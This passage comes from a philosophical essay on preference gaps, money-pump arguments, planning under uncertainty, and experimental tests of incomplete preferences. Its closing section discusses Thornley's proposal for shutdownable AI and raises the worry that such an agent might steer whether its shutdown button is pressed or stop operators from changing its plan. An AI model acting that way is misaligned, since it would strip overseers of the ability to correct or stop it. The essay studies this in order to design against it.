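So far, the woman has known every offer in advance. Wentworth objects that real agents seldom do, however carefully they think about the future. When someone offers the two friends an anchovy pizza for their mushroom one, they don't know whether they will later be able to trade the anchovy pizza for a pepperoni one. Wentworth thinks small decision trees describe such situations badly, because they implicitly assign zero probability to most possible trades.

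This objection affects the upward sequence much more than the downward one. In the downward sequence, the woman only has to remember that she gave up A+. Even if the offer of A comes as a surprise, she can still see that A is worse than what she had, and refuse.

Memory is enough in any series of swaps where she can always refuse and keep what she holds. Suppose she accepts whatever she prefers to her present holding and otherwise follows Thornley's first policy. She will then never hold anything worse than something she has turned down:

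- If she prefers an offer to her holding, she can safely accept it. If the offer were worse than some X she had turned down, her holding would be worse than X as well, and so far it has not been worse than anything she turned down.
- If she accepts an offer across a gap, the policy has already checked that it is not worse than anything she turned down. What she gives up is not better than it either.
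- If she refuses an offer, she does not prefer it to what she keeps.

She therefore avoids the bad result in the downward sequence, the paying cycle and the Precaution Money Pump without knowing what comes next. But she can still miss an option that she would have seen only after accepting an earlier swap. This is the loss in the upward sequence, and to avoid it she needs some idea of what comes next.

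### Treating an uncertain offer as a lottery

Thornley answers that an agent can include its uncertainty in the plan. Suppose the woman holds A and can swap it for B. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the trader will then offer her A+, and a 0.5 chance that she would accept that offer. Swapping therefore gives her a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of ending with A+ and a 0.75 chance of ending with B.

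If a lottery's score on each of her rankings is the average of its outcomes' scores, weighted by probability, this lottery scores 0.25 × 11 + 0.75 × 0 = 2.75 on the market ranking and 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.75 on the family ranking. A scores 10 on the market ranking and 0 on the family ranking. The two rankings therefore disagree, and she has a preference gap between keeping A and swapping. She may do either, and neither choice is dominated.

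The gap lasts until the better offer is very likely:

| Chance of the offer of A+ | Chance that she accepts it | Average scores if she swaps | Compared with A at (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (2.75, 7.75) | Gap |
| 0.5 | 1 | (5.5, 5.5) | Gap |
| 0.9 | 1 | (9.9, 1.9) | Gap |
| 0.95 | 1 | (10.45, 1.45) | She prefers to swap |

At a chance of 10/11, or about 91 per cent, the swap equals A on the market ranking and is ahead on the family ranking. From that point on, the Caprice Rule requires her to swap. A larger sweetening would lower the threshold. If it added 5 points to each score, a chance of two in three would be enough.

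Someone might think that she should swap A for B, however small the chance that she will then be offered A+. If she plans to accept A+ whenever she can, swapping can end only with A+, which she prefers to A, or with B, which she does not consider worse than A. So she seems to risk nothing by swapping, and she might gain.

Thornley gives two reasons for rejecting this. First, the agent does have something to lose, since B is much worse than A on the market ranking. Someone choosing between careers as an accountant and a musician might reasonably not be swayed towards music by a small chance of getting the accounting job with an extra dollar of salary.

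Second, the principle behind the objection leads to circular preferences. It tells her to prefer one gamble to another if it might turn out better and could not turn out worse. Take a coin toss and two gambles. Gamble 1 gives B− on heads and A+ on tails, and Gamble 2 gives A− on heads and B+ on tails. According to the principle:

- She must prefer B to Gamble 1, because B is better than B− on heads and has a gap with A+ on tails.
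- She must prefer Gamble 1 to A, because B− has a gap with A on heads and A+ is better than A on tails.
- She must prefer A to Gamble 2, because A is better than A− on heads and has a gap with B+ on tails.
- She must prefer Gamble 2 to B, because A− has a gap with B on heads and B+ is better than B on tails.

She would then prefer B to Gamble 1, Gamble 1 to A, A to Gamble 2, and Gamble 2 to B. The principle is meant to keep her from a dominated result, but it would give her cyclic preferences, which the classic money pump exploits. This is a strong reply, at least to anyone who wants the principle to settle what she prefers in every such case.

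The second part of the Caprice Rule, which lets her choose by chance, causes more trouble under uncertainty. Suppose again that the chance of being offered A+ is 0.5. Keeping A is an acceptable plan, and so is taking B and keeping it even if A+ is offered. If she tosses a fair coin between these plans, she has equal chances of A and B. But if she takes B and accepts A+ whenever it is offered, she has equal chances of A+ and B, which is better. Before the toss, she would therefore prefer that plan to the toss, although each plan in the toss is acceptable by itself.

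She can avoid this by comparing coin tosses as well as definite plans. The toss between A and B then fails the test, while keeping A for certain still passes. The contract in *Why Not Subagents?* has a similar effect, since it moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. Petersen's proofs don't cover such tosses, because they apply only to trees with finitely many plans, and a coin can be weighted in infinitely many ways.

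Thornley's answer shows that planning does not require certainty about the offers. If the woman assigns probabilities to them, she can avoid any plan that is worse by her own estimate. Her actual results depend on how accurate her estimates are. If she puts the chance of the better offer at 0.5 when it is really 0.95, she may keep A, although she would have preferred to swap had she known the correct figure.

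If she has never thought of the later offer, she cannot give it a probability. Petersen points out that complete preferences would not help her in that case. An agent that is indifferent between A and B, and has no idea that B could lead to A+, may also keep A and regret it.

Complete preferences do make a difference once she has even a slight suspicion. If she added her two scores, A and B would be level, so a 1 per cent chance of A+ would make her swap. With two separate rankings, she can turn down the same swap even when the chance is as high as 90 per cent. A defender of gaps can reply that this is to be expected, because if a certain dollar does not settle the choice between the egg and the album, a small chance of a dollar will not settle it either.

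## Whether options already given up may guide a later choice

Nora and Clara each own a wedding album (B), and both have the preferences of the woman in the earlier examples. Nora got her album by giving up the egg with a dollar (A+). Clara found hers in an attic and never had the option of A+. A trader now offers each of them the plain egg (A) for the album. Neither woman has a preference between A and B, so Clara may accept or refuse, but it is less clear whether Nora may do the same.

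Under the rules for choosing by a plan, Nora must keep the album, because otherwise she ends up with A after turning down A+. Gustafsson thinks she is as free as Clara to take the egg, and his case against preference gaps depends on this. If Nora may take the egg, her first swap was a risk with no possible gain. The same caution that would have kept her from swapping makes an agent pay in the Precaution Money Pump. If her history rules out the egg, she ran no such risk and did not need the caution.

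### The case for treating them alike

According to decision-tree separability, what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Nora and Clara can reach the same two results, A at (10, 0) and B at (0, 10). *Money-Pump Arguments* treats Nora's loss of A+ as a sunk cost, which is a loss that no later choice can undo. Nora can't get A+ back by refusing the egg, just as someone who no longer wants to see a play can't get back the price of the ticket by sitting through it.

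In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley (not the Bradley who proposed Strong Maximality) defends preference gaps but reports two further arguments for the principle. One comes from Adam Elga, who finds it odd that different rules should apply to the same choice depending on whether it comes at the end of a series. If Nora and Clara now have the same preferences, Elga sees nothing that could justify the difference.

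The other argument comes from Brian Hedden, who holds that what is rational for a person at a given time depends only on her mental state at that time. Bradley thinks this obviously implies separability, but it seems to need a further premise. Nora remembers giving up A+ and Clara has no such memory, so their present mental states differ. To treat them alike, one has to add that only their preferences matter, not their memories. Anyone who thinks Nora's history is relevant will reject that premise.

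Nora might use her memory of the first swap as evidence of what she intended. If that swap was rational, she must have made it to keep the album, since swapping twice would only have cost her a dollar. She could then conclude that she should keep it. Gustafsson calls this *forward induction*, deliberating on the assumption that one's past choices were rational. He objects that it doesn't explain why she should now care whether her first choice was rational. Keeping the album may make that choice look better, but it doesn't get her anything she prefers.

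### Counting the past as part of the result

Nora could accept separability and still refuse the egg if she cared about how she came to have it. She might prefer the album to getting the egg alone when she could have had the egg and a dollar. Her options would then differ from Clara's, and she would be following an ordinary preference.

The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which it seems reasonable to let a lost possibility guide a later choice. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Once the coin has favoured Abigail, the mother is no longer indifferent and prefers to give Abigail the treat. It seems to matter to her that Benjamin had a chance, even though that chance has gone.

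Gustafsson agrees that her preference is reasonable but explains it differently. He thinks she cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different result from Abigail getting it unfairly. If every such distinction counted, an agent could excuse any series of choices by describing the results more finely, so he treats two results as different only if an agent may rationally care about the difference. He thinks an agent may rationally care about fairness, but not about having missed a dollar when nothing else depends on having missed it. He admits that this limits what people may rationally want, which purely formal versions of decision theory do not do.

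Gustafsson can say this and still hold that Nora's two swaps, taken together, are irrational. Paying for something is irrational when one could have kept it for free, but not necessarily once the free option is gone.

His restriction would be too severe if it excluded Nora's future feelings. If she would be annoyed with herself whenever she looked at the egg, taking it would give her a worse future than it would give Clara, and she could refuse it for that reason. But the rules for choosing by a plan require her to refuse even if she would never think about the dollar again, so they need a different justification.

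### Following a plan unless one prefers not to

*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. The version that matters most for preference gaps is the *Conservative Approach*, under which an agent follows the plan it has adopted unless it prefers not to.

This requires much less of Nora than resolute choice would require of the professor whose preferences are cyclic. He can keep his full professorship for free only by refusing the assistant post at the last offer, even though he prefers it. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's overall preference. Bradley quotes a similar objection from Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who think that choosing against a preference to carry out a plan would conflict with the very notion of a preference. Nora doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she can keep the album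 without choosing against her preferences. Gustafsson accepts that his objection to the professor's plan does not apply to hers.

He also accepts that the Conservative Approach, if rationality requires it, would block his argument for precaution. The Precaution Money Pump would then fail, and so would his argument for Completeness. A mere habit of keeping to plans would not have this effect. Such a habit is consistent with separability, since Nora and Clara would both still be permitted to take the egg, even if Nora never did. To answer Gustafsson, a defender of gaps has to show that it would be irrational for Nora to take the egg.

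Gustafsson argues against this by considering the last offer in the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose an agent planned to refuse all four offers and keep A. It has refused the first three and must now choose between A at (10, 0) and B−, the album with a dollar's payment, at (−1, 9). At the start, the agent did not prefer the plan ending in A to the one ending in B−. It presumably rejected the B− plan only because a third plan would have given it B, the same album without the payment. By the last offer, B is no longer available, so that reason has gone. If the agent takes B−, its earlier refusal of B looks like a mistake, but Gustafsson sees no mistake in the final choice.

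Gustafsson makes the same objection in an online exchange about a policy of ruling out the soured option. He says he is not assuming that agents have poor memories. An agent may remember that it could have had the better version, but nothing it can still choose is better than the soured one. He adds that wanting to avoid money pumps is not enough to support the policy, because an agent could also avoid them by having complete preferences. He also does not see why this reasoning should be less plausible for artificial agents.

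His point about complete preferences is fair if the policy's only merit is that it prevents losses. But someone may already believe, on other grounds, that a gap between the egg and the album is rational. For that person, the policy is a way to make choices despite the gap, and complete preferences are not rationally required.

### A past choice as a tie-breaker

The usual complaint about sunk costs is that people let them override what they now want. The theatregoer who stays because she has paid, for example, loses an evening she would rather spend elsewhere. Nora has no such preference against keeping the album, so the complaint does not apply to her.

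Bradley develops this thought through a puzzle he takes from Hedden. One box contains tickets for a safari, and another contains tickets for a scuba-diving holiday. A person has a gap between the holidays, and $50 would not settle it either way. On Monday she puts $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday she takes one box home. If she puts the money with the safari tickets and then takes the scuba tickets, she could have had the same holiday and $50 more. Three plausible claims conflict:

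1. She can rationally have a gap between the holidays.
2. She may take any option if she prefers none of the others to it.
3. After putting the money in one box, she may not take the other.

Bradley rejects the second claim. He still holds that she may not take an option if she prefers another, and that she may take one if it is at least as preferred as all the others. But when two options are in a preference gap, he thinks her preferences do not determine whether each is permissible.

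She must then *pick*, a term Bradley takes from Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, who distinguished picking from choosing, which is done for a reason. When a shopper picks one soup can from a shelf of identical cans, any method will do. But Bradley argues that when the options are in a gap, some methods are more rational than others, and a good method makes later picks fit earlier ones. By putting the money with the safari tickets, the person commits herself to taking them.

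Bradley thinks that picking creates commitments in the same way that assertion does. A person who asserts something is committed to its logical consequences, including those she has not thought of. Nora's commitment to the album would therefore apply even if she had made no plan and the offer of the egg surprised her. This helps answer an objection from Peterson, who thinks that making a plan is no solution because people may face offers they did not foresee.

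Bradley grants that Nora has no especially strong reason to honour the commitment on any one occasion. He compares this to exercise: skipping one Tuesday hardly matters, but exercising regularly does a person good. Nora has to decide somehow, she has no reason against deciding this way, and doing so consistently keeps her from needlessly losing money.

The two rankings show why she needs a tie-breaker. They place the three options in these orders:

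| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | A+ (11) | A (10) | B (0) |
| Family | B (10) | A+ (1) | A (0) |

Both rankings place A+ above A, but the album (B) comes last on the market ranking and first on the family ranking. If Nora followed one ranking throughout, she would end up with A+ or B. She gets A only by using the family ranking to swap A+ for the album and then the market ranking to swap the album for A. A tie-breaker that requires her second choice to fit the ranking behind her first keeps her with the family ranking, so she keeps the album.

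Bradley gives a more general version of this argument. If one of a person's rankings recommends a whole series of choices, it also recommends each choice when she comes to it. No step can then go against a preference that all her rankings share, so she can always complete the series without acting against her preferences. Bradley leaves the full proof for later work.

He credits the basic idea to Ruth Chang, who wrote in 2005 that when two things are on a par, a person's other choices limit which of them she may choose. Either choice is permissible considered alone, but her earlier choices may make one of them impermissible. Nora and Clara are equally free to take the egg if that choice is considered alone, but only Clara is free to take it once their earlier choices are taken into account.

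Bradley leaves open whether breaking the commitment would be irrational for Nora or just less rational than keeping it, and he allows that commitments may weaken with time or after a change of heart. This makes his view easier to accept but less useful against Gustafsson, who needs only the claim that taking the egg is not irrational. If Nora's second swap is not recommended but also not irrational, Gustafsson can still say that the irrational step must be the first one.

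### Abraham turns back

Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, argues that decisions cannot create reasons, which would rule out the firmer view that Nora's decision to have the album gave her a new reason to keep it. Suppose a person has no reason for or against doing something and happens to decide to do it. If deciding created a reason, her reasons would now favour the act, and she ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that she could create an obligation just by deciding. He calls this the *bootstrapping objection* and credits it to Michael Bratman.

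On Broome's own account, consistency requires a person to act on her intention unless she deliberately gives it up, which she may do without a reason. Broome applies this to choices between values that cannot be compared. The requirement would rule out Nora making the second swap while she still intended to keep the album. But she could decide to give up that intention and take the egg, so the requirement would not reliably protect her from the loss.

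The biblical story of Abraham and Isaac, which Broome also uses in discussing such values, shows why one might not want a stricter requirement. God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son. Suppose Abraham has a preference gap between obeying God and saving Isaac. He sets out for the mountain but turns back halfway. Isaac lives, as he would have if they had stayed at home, but he now knows what his father meant to do. This makes turning back a soured version of staying at home, so Abraham has gone through the downward sequence, with staying at home as A+, the sacrifice as B and turning back as A.

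Under Thornley's policy, Abraham may not turn back, because he has already turned down staying at home, which he prefers to turning back. It is hard to believe that he would have to go on and kill his son only because he had set out. A defender of the policy could say that most people who imagine the story assume that Abraham has come to prefer saving Isaac, in which case the Conservative Approach would let him turn back. If he still has a preference gap between the two, he doesn't prefer turning back to the sacrifice, so the policy doesn't make him act against his preferences. Even so, a strict rule about past choices looks less attractive in this case than in the cases with eggs and albums.

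### A faulty series with no faulty step

One could agree that Nora may take the egg and that she was right to think she could take the album, but still criticize her for doing both. On this view, the fault lies in the two swaps together. This is consistent with separability, which concerns single choices, but it rejects the principle that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice.

That principle seems obvious partly because it holds in ordinary cases. If an agent has a single ranking with numerical scores, and no swap lowers its score, then no series of swaps can lower it, because changes of zero or more cannot add up to a loss. This can fail with two rankings, since each of Nora's swaps raises her score on one of them, but the two swaps together lower her score on both. Experience with complete preferences is therefore a poor guide to how single swaps relate to the whole series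 when an agent has preference gaps.

Gustafsson argues for the principle on the grounds that a prohibition on only the series as a whole could never guide anyone's choices, and this argument doesn't depend on such experience. A defender of the prohibition can reply that it is still useful for judging past choices. Nora's accountant may truthfully tell her that she wasted a dollar by making both swaps, without being able to say which she should have refused. But this describes the result more than it criticizes her reasoning, and if neither choice was a mistake, it is unclear what she should learn from it.

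### The view that nothing went wrong

A simpler response is that Nora made no mistake. Bradley reads Hedden as favouring this answer to the holiday puzzle, and Ryan Doody as agreeing. If a colleague had put the $50 in with the safari tickets and Nora had then taken the scuba tickets, nobody would call either of them irrational. If rationality concerns only a person's state of mind at a particular time, it shouldn't matter that Nora did both herself.

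The comparison is less convincing because the person knew on Monday what she would face on Tuesday. Although she could not have decided for her colleague, she could have considered in advance what she herself would choose. Bradley's argument starts from the intuition that leaving the money behind is irrational, so it will not persuade anyone who lacks that intuition.

In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) accepts that incomplete preferences alone leave an agent vulnerable to money pumps, but he argues that the money-pump argument for Transitivity is more serious than the one for Completeness. The paper is mainly about the *Never Worse Principle*, which forbids preferring one option to another that never does worse. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with preference gaps must violate Transitivity if it obeys this principle. On his view, a defender of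 gaps who adopted the principle would therefore face a second, more serious money pump.

The professor's circular preferences require him to make every swap in his pump, whereas Nora's preferences permit her to refuse. This difference supports the view that her vulnerability is less serious than his, but not the claim that it is no problem.

### What each answer costs

If Nora's past limits her choice, an adviser who knows all her preferences and everything on offer still cannot tell her whether to take the egg without asking what she once turned down. If the limit depends on what she actually gave up, she may forget about A+ and then break the limit with no way of knowing. If it depends on what she remembers, forgetting A+ removes the limit, and Clara would have to refuse the egg if she falsely remembered giving up A+.

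Anyone who agrees with Gustafsson that her past is irrelevant, and who thinks that somebody who loses a dollar this way has made a mistake, must place the mistake in the first swap. They must then fault that swap even when the woman making it correctly expects to keep the album. They can avoid this by faulting the series of swaps instead, but that criticism gives her no guidance when she is choosing.

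The view that she did nothing wrong becomes harder to accept as the number of trades rises. If she is free to disregard the past, she may repeat the cycle of paid trades each time she completes it. Anyone who finds no fault in the first cycle must also find none in the twentieth, although by then her debts have taken her from (10, 0) to (0, −10).

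## Whether the agent really has a gap, before and after the trades

The arguments so far assume that the woman has a preference gap between the egg and the album, but she may only think she has one. She may prefer the egg or the album without knowing it, or her preferences may be too vague to favour either. A similar doubt arises after the trades, because an agent that avoids every loss by planning may act just like an agent that ranked everything from the start.

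### Other ways to read the three comparisons

Thornley sometimes models a preference gap as an imprecise exchange rate. His example is a person who cares about love and money and whose exchange rate between them runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The same device fits the woman's two rankings. Let *w* be the weight she gives to the market ranking and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to the family ranking. If she adds up the weighted scores, A gets 10*w*, A+ gets 10*w* + 1, and B gets 10 − 10*w*. Her order depends on the weight:

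| Weight on the market ranking | Her order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | B, A+, A |
| Between 0.45 and 0.5 | A+, B, A |
| Above 0.5 | A+, A, B |

No single weight *w* supports both swaps in the downward sequence. Swapping A+ for B makes sense only if *w* is at most 0.45, and swapping B for A only if *w* is at least 0.5.

Suppose first that her weight is a definite number between 0.4 and 0.6, but she doesn't know which. If she makes both swaps, at least one goes against what she really prefers. She loses because she doesn't know her own preferences. Those preferences are complete, so her loss is no evidence against gaps.

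Ignorance alone does not explain why the dollar doesn't settle her choice. If she thinks every weight in the range is equally likely and goes by the average, the egg and the album both score 5, and the egg with the dollar scores 6. She should then take A+ over B, just as an indifferent person would. To explain her hesitation, we must also assume either that she doesn't choose by averages or that she cannot say how likely the different weights are, which only moves the gap from her preferences to her probabilities.

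One commenter on Thornley's example of the accountant and the musician offers a milder version of this reading, in which any agent that represents its preferences with limited precision will have tiny gaps. By its own standards, the agent would do better with more precision, though the amounts at stake are usually small. This is plausible for a gap that remains after a few cents are added, but less so for the woman's original gap, which was still there after the ninth dollar.

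If her preferences are instead vague, there is no hidden fact for her to discover. On a common treatment of vagueness, a claim is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making the vague term precise. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, it is true that she prefers A+ to A. It is also true that she has some ranking of the egg and the album, since she has one at every weight, but it is neither true nor false that she prefers the egg. If she makes both swaps, it is true that at least one went against her preferences, even if there is no fact about which one.

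Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for Transitivity fails if preferences may rationally be incomplete, but works if they must be complete, even if they may be indeterminate. An agent violates Transitivity if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, but not X ≽ Z. If its preferences are complete, then Z ≻ X, which closes a loop that an exploiter can try to use. If they may be incomplete, the agent may simply have a preference gap between X and Z, and then there is no loop. Indeterminate preferences close the loop again, because every way of making them precise gives a complete ranking.

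The woman satisfies Transitivity, and if her preferences are indeterminate, she does not violate Completeness either, so her loss in the single-sweetening pump cannot show that violating Completeness is irrational. She loses because she acts on one way of making her preferences precise when she gives up A+, and on another when she gives up B.

Chang's notion of parity makes much less difference. If the egg and the album are on a par, neither is at least as preferred as the other, so there is still a preference gap between them by the definitions used here. Completeness fails and every arrangement of trades works as before, so parity doesn't protect the woman from the trader. If Gustafsson's argument against gaps succeeds, it counts equally against preferences that treat options as on a par.

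### What experiments can detect

Danan (2005) explains in *Dissertation Abstract* that if we assume a person's preferences are complete, her choices reveal them straightforwardly, since she weakly prefers x to y if and only if she selects x when offered the two. Without that assumption, she may have selected x despite having a preference gap between x and y. Experimenters who want to find gaps therefore have to offer something besides the two options.

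One way to test for a gap is to let people postpone the choice. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects postpone a choice between lotteries and sure amounts at a small cost, and concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete. The cost helps to exclude indifference, since an indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay. But someone who slightly prefers the lottery today may also pay to wait, even though her preferences are complete, if she expects to learn something or to feel differently next week. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) make this criticism in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, arguing that the result reveals gaps only if one assumes a link between having them and wanting to stay flexible.

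In their own experiments, each subject made 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls, and drawing a ball of her chosen colour would win her €15. One urn had a known mix, which changed from 100 red balls to 100 black balls in steps of five. The other had the same unknown mix every time. She could also select a middle option, labelled as indifference between the urns, which let a fair random device choose for her. One of the 21 choices, drawn at random, determined her pay.

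This comes close to the small-improvement test. Let A be the known urn with 45 winning balls, A+ the known urn with 50, and B the unknown urn. The five extra balls are worth 75 cents on average, and anybody who wants the prize prefers A+ to A. An indifferent subject should choose the middle option at most once, because a five-ball difference would give them a preference. A subject who chooses it both for A against B and for A+ against B has the pattern the money pump requires.

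Cettolin and Riedl ran three versions of their experiment, each with different students at Maastricht University. They left out subjects who made plainly bad choices at the ends of the list, such as taking the unknown urn over a certain win.

| Version | Subjects recruited | Subjects analysed | Alternative to the known urn | Used the coin at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-Ambi | 55 | 35 | Unknown urn, €15 prize | 48% |
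| Risk-Sure | 50 | 40 | €7.50 for certain | About 10% |
| Risk-Ambi-high | 53 | 38 | Unknown urn, €20 prize | About 60% |

In Risk-Ambi, more than 35 per cent of the subjects used the coin at least three times. Among those who used it more than once, 83 per cent did so in consecutive choices, as one would expect if a preference gap covered several choices in a row on the list.

Risk-Sure tests whether error alone could produce the pattern. If subjects used the coin whenever two options seemed nearly equal in value, they should have done so repeatedly here too, but very few did. People might also treat middling probabilities as much the same, so that five more balls make no difference to them. The researchers estimated this insensitivity for each subject from 33 further lotteries. Of the 17 subjects in Risk-Ambi who had used the coin repeatedly, only three were insensitive enough for this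 to explain their choices.

Risk-Ambi-high raises the prize on the unknown urn by €5, to €20. This bonus is not small, and it went to a different group of people from those in Risk-Ambi. It should move the gap along the list without closing it. Suppose a subject thinks the chance of winning from the unknown urn is between 33 and 47 per cent. With equal prizes, she might use the coin when the known urn has 35, 40 or 45 winning balls. With the bonus, someone with the same beliefs might use it at 45, 50, 55 or 60. Subjects in Risk-Ambi-high used the coin significantly more often at 55 and 60 winning balls than those in Risk-Ambi. They also used it slightly more often overall, 2.6 times on average against 2.1, but that difference was not statistically significant.

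A taste for randomising is harder to rule out. A person with complete preferences may want the coin because a toss between the two urns leaves her less exposed to the unknown mix than choosing the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed a further task to separate the two explanations. Of the subjects with the original pattern, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, about a third as a taste for randomising predicts, and the rest in a way that fits both. Since about half of all subjects had shown the pattern, perhaps a quarter of all subjects had gaps that a taste for randomising would not explain equally well. The published version also reports that intransitive indifference under risk and certainty does not account for the results. That matters because the middle option asked people to call themselves indifferent, and the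 coffee drinker who cannot taste one lump of sugar would do so repeatedly without having a gap.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, likewise find that people randomise deliberately because they are indifferent, want to hedge or have incomplete preferences. They work out which choices broad classes of complete preferences could produce, and treat any other choices as a sign that the person cannot rank the options. They report that flexible models of complete preferences often fail to explain the choices that conflict with subjective expected utility.

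Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, estimated subjects' preferences from their choices between monetary gambles instead of relying on a coin. They paid subjects according to these estimates rather than the choices themselves, so a subject who invented a ranking risked distorting the estimate that determined her pay. 39 per cent of subjects expressed incompleteness. The level of incompleteness was about the same among people who were certain of their beliefs and when the gambles had objective probabilities, so Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of it to imprecise tastes.

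This is hard to reconcile with Risk-Sure, in which subjects knew the odds and seldom used the coin twice. But the tasks differ. Comparing a gamble with €7.50 in cash may be easier than comparing two gambles, and a person who admits that she cannot rank two things may still not want a coin to decide between them.

An experiment can also give subjects a separate way to report indifference. In the design of *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), subjects start with some money and may choose several items from a menu. A subject who chooses the whole menu gets a random item from it and keeps all her money. A subject who chooses only some of the items later gets to pick one of them for free, but she loses part of her money if she switches to an item she left out. Subjects can therefore report indifference without losing money, and they have a reason not to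 report a preference they may soon abandon.

Inconsistent choices alone are weaker evidence of a gap. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that in many experiments people choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and that researchers often interpret this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But indifferent people would also switch, as would people with complete preferences who make random mistakes.

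Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, accept that random error could explain some instability, but put more weight on preferences that reverse systematically. In one study they describe, psychologists asked people to compare a complete clean-up of a polluted beach, at $750,000 a year, with a partial clean-up at $250,000. Of the 104 people who simply chose between them, 48 per cent took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people named the figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Random mistakes would be unlikely to favour one programme so strongly.

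Even so, inferring gaps from reversals depends on how "preference" is defined. Cailloux and Destercke count something as a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of presentation. Someone with a looser definition could say that the two ways of asking produced different complete rankings.

The urn experiments are therefore the best evidence that some people's failure to rank two options survives a modest improvement to one of them. They do not show that the failure is rational. They also do not show what the subjects would do in a pump, because no subject could trade one urn for another and then trade that one for a worse version of the first.

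### Whether a plan amounts to a complete ranking

Wentworth objects that when an agent with preference gaps follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's rule for choosing among plans, its gaps stop making a difference almost at once. The agent somehow picks one of its acceptable plans at the start, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen calls this kind of worry the *trammelling* concern, meaning that repeated choices may gradually confine an agent with gaps to behaving like one without them.

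Petersen's reply separates what an agent may do, what it must do and what it actually does. A hungry and thirsty mule stands equally far from a bale of hay and a bucket of water, and cannot compare the two. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way and the water is still acceptable to it. Petersen counts an agent as trammelled only if repeated choice shrinks the set of options it may choose. This doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree, because the outcomes it may reach are the ones that were acceptable at the outset.

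Wentworth thinks this definition misses the problem. If an agent's preferences became more complete over the years, nobody would deny it just because they couldn't have predicted which complete ranking the agent would reach. He argues that in Petersen's account the same thing happens in the first instant. Observers see only what the agent does, and after that instant its behaviour reveals no gap.

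A single series of choices can make the two sides look equally right. Petersen describes an agent that picks one item from A and B+ and then a further item from A+ and B, and keeps both. With the woman's scores, and with B+ (the album with a dollar) at (1, 11), the possible pairs are as follows:

| What she ends up with | Total scores | Market weight at which she would choose this pair |
|---|---|---|
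| A and A+ | (21, 1) | 0.55 or more |
| B+ and A+ | (12, 12) | From 0.45 to 0.55 |
| B+ and B | (1, 21) | 0.45 or less |
| A and B | (10, 10) | None |

Petersen's rule permits the first three pairs and forbids the last, which is worse than B+ and A+ on both rankings. The forbidden pair is also the only one that no weight supports. Someone who watched her once could therefore always find a complete ranking that explained what she did.

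The match is not always exact. Suppose that a vase, C, scores (4, 4). Neither A nor B is higher on both rankings, so she may choose C from the three. But no weighting puts C first, because at any weight either A or B scores at least 5. C is ruled out only if she also considers a fair coin toss between A and B, which averages (5, 5) and so beats C on both rankings. If an agent with finitely many plans compares such tosses as well, every plan it may follow comes first, or joint first, on some weighting of its rankings. Wentworth's description is exactly right for such an agent within one series of choices.

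It does not follow that one ranking explains the agent's behaviour across separate choices. Thornley points out that when the available trades don't form a money pump, an agent with gaps can reliably choose A+ over A and still choose either option when offered B with A or B with A+. As the first section showed, no single utility function fits this pattern, even one that gives some options equal utility. Petersen adds that if an observer explains the agent's choices among A, A+ and B by supposing that it is indifferent between A+ and B, the observer must predict that it will always take B+ from a menu of A+, B and B+, but the agent may take A+ instead.

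A commenter suggested to Thornley that one can describe such an agent as rolling a die before each game to pick a utility function and playing the whole game by it. Thornley thought this sounded right and close to an existing theorem. The woman would instead draw a new weight before each separate choice. She would take A+ over A at every weight, but her choice between the album and either version of the egg would vary with the draw.

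How much this concedes to Wentworth depends on what counts as one game. Petersen treats later decisions as continuations of the earlier tree. If the woman foresees every offer of her life, all her choices belong to a single tree, and one ranking may account for everything she does. The gap would then show only in what she might have done instead. An observer could test for that by offering the same life to many copies of her, but not by watching her once.

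The dispute arose from Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down. Wentworth fears that such a system would pick a plan in which somebody presses the shutdown button, or one in which nobody does, and would then prevent its operators from changing it. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans is not enough to keep a system shutdownable, and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal. One, roughly, requires the system not to mind shifts of probability between shutdown times.

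Another commenter supports the charge with the upward sequence. An agent that holds A, and knows that B leads to A+, must swap A for B, although it has no preference between them. If the button stays unpressed in A and A+ but somebody presses it in B, the agent will reliably influence the button. Petersen answers that the agent may still end with either A+ or B, so neither is compulsory. That is true of the final outcomes, but it doesn't answer the commenter's point about the first step. An agent that always swapped A for B when offered that trade in isolation would count as preferring B, and here the prospect of A+ produces the same swap every time.

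### Gaps filled at once and gaps filled one at a time

A person who avoids the downward sequence by refusing A after giving up A+ is, for the time being, reliably choosing the album over the plain egg. Thornley considers how this differs from acquiring a preference for the album. He grants that it doesn't differ if preferring something just means reliably choosing it. But preference can be defined more strictly, so that an agent must also take opportunities to shift probability towards what it prefers, and an agent might refuse A without doing that.

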